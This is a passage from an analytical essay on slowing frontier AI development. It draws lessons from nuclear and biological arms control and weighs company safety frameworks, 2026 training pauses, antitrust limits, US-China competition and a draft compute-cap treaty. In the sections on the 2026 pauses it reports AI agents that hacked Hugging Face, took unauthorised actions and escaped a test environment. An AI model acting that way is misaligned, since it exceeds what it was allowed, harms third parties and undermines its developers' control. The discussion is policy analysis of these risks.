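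The pause shows that competitors can stop voluntarily, but the conditions were easier than in AI. An AI company can benefit from research without publishing it, and no single funder can cut off its money.

### The nuclear test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which wasn't part of it, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever built.

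Both superpowers had a lot to gain from testing, because they were still designing warheads for their new missiles. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium even though it could not hide the breach. It had prepared its tests in secret, so it had a head start. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start its own main series in the atmosphere. In the repeated game, k should therefore include the time a rival needs to respond as well as the time it needs to detect a breach. An AI company that has dismantled its research teams during a pause would face a similar delay.

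The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from their fallout, flashes or sound. None of the three original parties has tested there since. But the treaty left its parties little reason to cheat, because they could keep testing underground. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, didn't sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

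The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests partly because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. At the time, distant instruments couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would accept only a few visits a year. The ban on tests that outsiders could detect lasted, but it pushed the arms race into underground testing, which was harder to monitor. A ban on releasing AI models could similarly push development into internal use, where outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

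Countries have shown the least restraint in nuclear testing when they had the most to gain or when violations were hardest to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, has never entered into force, but the established nuclear powers stopped openly testing in the 1990s, helped by a worldwide network of sensors. By then they had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could use computer simulations, so another explosion would have taught them relatively little. The countries that tested afterwards, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had never signed the treaty and had much more to learn. American officials have also accused Russia and China of secret tests too small for the sensors to identify reliably.

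### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, to hide much of a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992,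 17 years after the treaty took effect.

The repeated-game condition shows how much such a delay matters. If R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.95 per year, and a breach is detected after one year, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating for any T up to 41. If detection takes 17 years, the threat deters cheating only for T up to about 4.4, so even a modest gain would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

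The threat was also weak because the United States had little reason to restart its biological weapons programme. It had given up these weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. When it began to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating, it protested but did not restart the programme. The Soviet Union could therefore expect to keep getting a payoff close to T even if it was caught. Some former participants in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, inspections might have helped by exposing the Soviet programme and by showing that the American one had ended.

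Secret AI research is more like biological weapons work than nuclear testing, because it happens indoors, with equipment that also has legitimate uses, and produces no signal that a distant sensor could detect. But frontier research needs enormous amounts of computing power, which is harder to conceal than a laboratory. The gain from cheating could also be larger than in any of these cases, because a secretly built AI model could speed up the research that produces its successor, whereas a secret nuclear test or a stock of anthrax didn't speed up the next weapons programme.

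## Competition between companies

Frontier AI companies have no treaty with one another, but their safety frameworks describe how a competitor's conduct could change their own. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that OpenAI's own precautions prevent less harm once someone else has released a dangerous model. The clause drew criticism within a day, according to Fortune (2025).

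Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. The 2025 version committed it "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A footnote let the company lower those safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but otherwise it had to stop. The new version requires Anthropic to delay in only two cases. If it is clearly ahead, it has to delay at most until its lead is gone. If its safeguards are clearly worse than those of every comparable rival, it has to delay only until they match.

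Anthropic's main reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of this argument. In a post quoted by ArcaMax, the company also blamed a policy environment that "has shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth".

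The two companies' clauses differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is the usual situation. This uncertainty weakens Anthropic's promise more than OpenAI's. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without them, whereas Anthropic can go ahead unless it has evidence that its competitors are behind or better protected.

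Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies helped create the race they now use as an excuse. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their promises into law. This criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have made it hard for the government to block a model.

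### What the 2026 pauses cost

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level, regardless of what its rivals did. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in hacking ability, not in AI research. OpenAI delayed the release and stopped much of the work on Astra, but continued any training and evaluation that met stricter security rules. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described OpenAI's safeguards for a release. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was available to customers. The promise interrupted OpenAI's work, but the halt was partial and short, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough.

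OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

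The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If a company had to monitor all its research this way, the same chips would do 83% as much research (1/1.2). Under Gan's equation, in which the pace of progress rises with the square root of computing power, progress would be about 9% slower, and the company would lose about a month each year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

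OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks, although it was in a poor position to lose ground to competitors. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some of its investors were disappointed. A pause by a company in that position is better evidence of restraint than one by a company with a comfortable lead. But Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also announced the pause only after some training had resumed, so outsiders could not check it. Some commentators quoted in the article suspected that a company could call a delay a safety pause when its training was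 going badly.

Anthropic disclosed a pause two weeks after OpenAI disclosed one. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because its agents took unauthorised actions in two incidents. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed its safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging. Their pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced what each lost to the other by pausing, although neither company has described any coordination.

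OpenAI's second pause, in September, was the most relevant to AI research. After another agent escaped its test environment, an OpenAI manager wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Inference means running a model, so staff could not use those models for research either. While it lasted, the pause restricted internal use much as a waiting period would. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but no outside estimate of that harm exists.

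These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes hold back alone. But security failures prompted all three, though OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its research as a reason for the first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

### Support for pacing, and pressure from investors

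Executives give up much less by publicly supporting a slowdown than by slowing their own companies. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Amodei signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a September call for shared standards, still listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, though OpenAI wants people to remain involved in the process.

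Altman also told staff in September that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Such a company loses less by slowing research because it can use the freed computing power to serve waiting customers. It could still lose those customers later if a rival builds a better model.

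A company's plan to sell shares to the public makes its motives for supporting a slowdown harder to judge. According to The Next Web, in June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, called for a coordinated slowdown four days later, and released Claude Fable 5 four days after that. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) highlights how soon the call followed the filing. The timing proves little either way, because a slowdown might protect a leader's position but would also postpone the growth that investors are paying for. Once a company's shares trade publicly, an announced pause could lower their price the same day, and employees who own shares would lose money too.

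### The race to the top

Amodei defends competing at the frontier by arguing that a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He acknowledges that being ahead gives a company the most influence but also speeds up the whole field.

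Some practices have spread between companies. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and two months later OpenAI announced a narrower pilot. A company can copy a report format or admit a few evaluators without falling behind, but a company that copies another's decision to slow down falls behind any that doesn't.

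Mowshowitz objects that while Anthropic's example encourages competitors to be more careful, its progress also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and he points out that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees only that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term. Such choices can also benefit the company. After Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Atlas Daily.

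Others have concluded that safety-minded people should not work at these companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

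Resignations put pressure on companies through skilled people's choices about where to work, which Amodei also relies on. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Altman's remarks about a coordinated pause followed widely shared warnings from former researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. But anyone who resigns loses a say in later decisions and can no longer report a breach from inside. Bengio's advice would do the most good if many people left together, or if they went on to work for regulators and independent evaluators, who need their expertise.

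### Why companies can't simply agree

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement between developers to do this could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

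A court might reject safety as a defence even if it did consider the reasons. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering worse and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

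The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement. A middle option, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement. Binding commitments, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to last, but they also make it easier to prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

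Setting an example therefore has a legal advantage over making a deal, which partly supports Amodei's approach. Clearer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

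Apart from the law, another obstacle is that each company may believe it is more careful than its rivals, and so conclude that it should be the one to keep going. No company paused after the 2023 letter, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. New companies could also undermine an agreement among today's leaders. In August 2026 Yicai reported that Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for almost 27 years, was leaving with several senior researchers to start a company. A start-up like that begins with much of its founders' expertise but isn't bound by the agreement, and it gains more from racing if the established companies have slowed down.

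A government mandate would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that would never have joined voluntarily, including new ones once they were large enough to be covered. Executives could tell investors that domestic competitors faced the same delay. But a mandate would not make secret research easier to detect, and companies would still try to influence its terms. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance.

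### Making companies share their internal models

Another approach would let companies race but reduce the advantage of winning. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a company that deployed a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at competing companies. Companies already restrict competitors' access to their models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5.

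Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. The first can use its coding model to build a better scientific model than the second. If the first had to share its coding model, the second could combine that model with its own data and stay ahead in science. Each company would then have less reason to pay for the best research model, since it could use someone else's. If they all invested less in such models, AI research would slow without a regulator having to judge whether any model was safe. Sharing would also let rivals' safety researchers look for faults in models that outsiders rarely see, such as the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

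At first, however, sharing would probably speed up AI progress. Suppose the leader's model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a rival's makes it 1.3 times as fast. Access to the leader's model would make the rival's research about 30% faster without slowing the leader's. More companies would also be close to the frontier, which tends to make a race more dangerous. The slowdown would come later, and only if companies cut their investment. They might not, because they also earn a great deal by selling access to coding models. And a company with more chips than its rivals would keep that advantage even if everyone used the same model.

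Under the proposal, regulators would also first have to find out which models each company used internally. They would then have to choose which competitors qualified for access, and prevent companies from offering a weakened copy or charging a prohibitive price. Wider access would give thieves more ways to reach the most capable models, and competitors might train their own models on the outputs. The proposal is useful mainly because it identifies an incentive that most other proposals leave in place, but it would need strong security and a limit on research speed during the transition.

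### Who gains from each kind of pacing

Companies that support pacing may disagree about which kind they want. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a company must pass before developing further, and speed limits on progress itself. Leicht would combine them in sequence. He thinks the political debate will stay confused until people specify what they mean by pacing, because opponents attack measures that nobody wants and supporters promise benefits that their measures wouldn't bring.

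Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though Leicht thinks they are also easy to evade. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht remarks that cynics might attribute this to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Such a company loses little under a limit on research, much less than a company whose value depends on staying ahead in research.

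The leading company reaches each safety gate first, and its competitors can catch up while it works on its safeguards. But if passing a gate requires expensive security and testing, small companies may never get through. The leader might then accept some delay in return for fewer competitors.

The effect of a speed limit depends on whether it restricts the rate of progress or the level of capability. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same pace. If a regulator slows both to the same lower rate, the follower never catches up. If the regulator sets a ceiling on capability instead, the follower catches up six months after the leader reaches it. Leaders therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a limit on the rate, and followers a ceiling. This makes it hard to tell self-interest from honest disagreement when companies argue over how to measure progress.

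Leicht argues that even people who want fast progress should support some pacing. He expects politicians to become alarmed by the speed of AI and, if nobody has prepared a better method, to shut down a company or ban new models. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, sees regulation itself as the greater danger. He compared a proposed AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune (2026). The risk of delay is a good reason to set deadlines for officials, but it applies much more to approval systems than to a limit on research computing power, which involves no queue. Sacks's objection that China would not adopt the same constraints applies to any limit that binds only American companies.

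## Competition between the United States and China

The most common objection to restraining AI companies in one country is that it would let another country take the lead. People who raise it usually mean that regulation would slow the United States but not China. Whether they are right depends on how far behind China is and how much of its progress comes from copying American work.

### How far behind China is

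China's best AI models are a few months behind America's. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the American labs' lead at six to nine months. Raschka's figure leaves out American companies' stronger, unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

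A lead of a few months becomes more valuable as research speeds up. If American progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace.

The gap in computing power is much larger, though estimates differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of total computing power and China had 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That is about three to one, but CSIS thought the gap in computing power was wider. Wang's ratio is about seven to one, and Parrack, of the research group Forethought, uses nine to one. These estimates come from different dates and methods, so they don't show that the American advantage is growing.

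American export policy could change the ratio quickly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would approve licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China, which the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called "nuts". The Brookings article that quotes Sullivan was more favourable to the sales, arguing that, without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls might fail while cutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. In November 2026 the administration tightened its limits on chip exports, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

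### How progress crosses the border

In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids much of the cost of working out how to create that model's abilities. But a distilled model mostly learns what the stronger model can already do, so distillation is better for catching up with a competitor than for overtaking it.

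In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes Anthropic's argument that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it has an interest in that explanation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

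Theft can transfer more than distillation can, because a thief who takes a model's weights has the whole model and can build the next one by also taking the training methods. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could take much of it overnight, and argues that frontier labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a state. He therefore counts time to improve security as a strategic benefit of slowing down.

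Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil or steal and worse algorithms to steal. This is true of whatever part of Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose a Chinese lab needs six months to reproduce each American advance. If the rate of American progress halves, so does the lab's. The lab stays six months behind, but the gap in capability shrinks to what used to be three months of progress.

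If the United States stopped completely, the Chinese lab would catch up with the last American model and then continue with its own research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

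Parrack thinks the United States can restrain the deployment of AI systems that accelerate AI research without falling behind China, because its real advantage is in computing power rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times faster when the two have equally capable models. The American lab could therefore give up some of its research computing power and still keep pace.

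By his estimate, a Chinese lab relying on its own research would move at roughly 53% of the American pace (1/1.9), so it would fall further behind every month. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that copying makes up much of the difference or that 1.9 is too high. If 1.9 is right, an American lab could slow to 53% of its current pace before a Chinese lab could gain on it through its own research. Dean and Larsen's proposed 15% cap on research computing power would slow the American lab to about 48% of its current pace under Gan's equation. The two labs would then do research at nearly the same speed, and the main threat to the American lead would be copying.

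Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow progress much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because the United States could also use its extra chips to run more AI in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If four American labs each matched it, the United States would still have 14 times as much.

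He lists three objections to his own argument:

- China might pool its computing power when the United States can't.
- Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident, and China might pull ahead.

The most serious threat to the American lead seems to be Chinese labs pooling their computing power. If three Chinese labs of equal size combined, the American lab's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research would be only about 8% faster than theirs. It could then slow down very little without losing its lead. American companies would struggle to do the same without government help, since antitrust law already makes it risky for them to agree on a pause. If export controls failed and the Chinese lab's computing power doubled, the American advantage in research speed would also shrink,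 from 1.9 times to about 1.3.

The third objection is central to the case against slowing down at all. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that the greatest danger is that Americans panic and lose the race to China. During the Cold War, the United States could respond to a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles. But better AI helps build better AI, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who wants to be as careful as humanly possible but warns of "losing a lead that is never recoverable".

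Brose could be right if AI research becomes a runaway process, because a country that started six months behind might be too far behind to catch up a year later. But so far China has stayed close despite always being behind. If it has done so by copying, the United States could also copy a Chinese leader, at least if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. A developer is also most likely to lose control of its own models in the runaway case, and winning the race is worth little to a country that can't control what it builds. Thiessen's argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects AI progress to compound rapidly but AI to remain easy to control.

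Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it, partly because stopping could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes people can build AI safely and, in a passage Lifland quotes, says Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently." His approach depends on the United States having a long enough lead to give up some of it for safety. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter export controls and action against distillation to protect that lead. It also supports safety talks with China and thinks they are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power.

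In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. An essay on Lawfare disputes the related assumption that American regulation would cede ground to China because China will not regulate AI.

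The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

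Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about how much time safety requires and about what would persuade China. Anthropic expects China to negotiate if the United States is in a strong position, whereas Lifland expects it to negotiate if the United States makes a sacrifice by pausing. Neither approach has been tried, and a pause could convince Chinese leaders that they have a chance to overtake the United States. A compute cap is easier to reverse than a pause that dismantles research teams, so it would be a less damaging way to test whether American restraint would persuade China.

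### Open-weight models and rules for leading companies

An open-weight model lets anyone with enough chips do AI research with it, including companies that a national law doesn't cover. Under the nine-month waiting period that Lifland and colleagues suggested, a small start-up in California or a lab in Beijing could use an open-weight model three months behind the frontier and have a better research assistant than OpenAI's own staff had. This advantage grows the longer one country makes its leading companies wait.

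This is less of a problem for a cap on research computing power, because a start-up that downloads an excellent model but has few chips still can't run the large experiments needed to do frontier research as fast as a large company.

Restrictions on releasing closed models are weaker still. If officials kept an American model off the market, an open-weight model might match its general ability about three months later and its hacking ability after six or seven. These delays might be somewhat longer, since other developers couldn't distil a model that wasn't on sale. Users of the open-weight model could remove its safeguards with further training. Anthropic can prevent its customers from using Fable to develop frontier AI, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such a restriction on people who have downloaded it.

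A country could forbid its own developers from publishing the weights of very capable models. That would help against theft and distillation by foreign rivals, but an American ban wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing their own weights. Slowing frontier development may do more, to the extent that open-weight developers depend on copying frontier models. If they don't depend on copying, a long slowdown would let them catch up, and the rules would then bind companies that were no longer ahead.

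### What an agreement would need

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual agreement. Like a trailing company, China would therefore have reason to prefer a ceiling on capability to a limit on the rate of progress, but the United States would lose its lead in models under a ceiling.

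*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit the size of training runs. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. The table also shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to complete a run of each size, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second.

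| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Less than a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Authorities approve and monitor the run | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

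The table shows why the draft forbids groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A smaller group could carry out an unapproved run in a week but would need years to pass the ceiling. A group of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Limiting the size of training runs wouldn't be enough, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the ceiling would produce a model that takes 81 times as much computation to train today, close to the state laws' threshold. Eventually even consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving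 cars.

Verification between rival states starts with less trust than a domestic audit. Each government would assume the other was hiding chips, so Scher and colleagues' plan doesn't rely on voluntary declarations. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption and inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

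Research is harder to inspect than data centres. The draft relies on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. But as AI does more of the research, fewer people would know about a secret project, which would make this part of the plan less effective.

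Scher and colleagues warn that their design works best if countries stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. By late 2026, METR believed that AI was already causing much of the acceleration at Anthropic, and the best open-weight model was only months behind. If such a model can do a large share of AI research, a treaty that lets people use existing models freely may already be too weak. A small unmonitored group of chips could run the model to search for better training methods, although testing those methods at scale would still take many chips.

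Under the draft, the response to open violations would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

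They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that governments would gain powers they could misuse. They also think governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest working towards it by starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What governments have done

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*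 (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions of the agreement from the White House and China's State Council.

The channel resembles the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It would not limit AI research, and a government might hesitate to send one that revealed what its models could do.

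The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that they nevertheless agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Bessent said afterwards they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American restrictions on chips could test the improved relationship.

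China's government has been more willing than the Trump administration to call for international AI governance, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But China gives up little by calling for coordination while it is behind the United States. None of the commitments either country made at the two summits would require its companies to slow their AI research. China's domestic measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, have the same weakness as many Western rules, because they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

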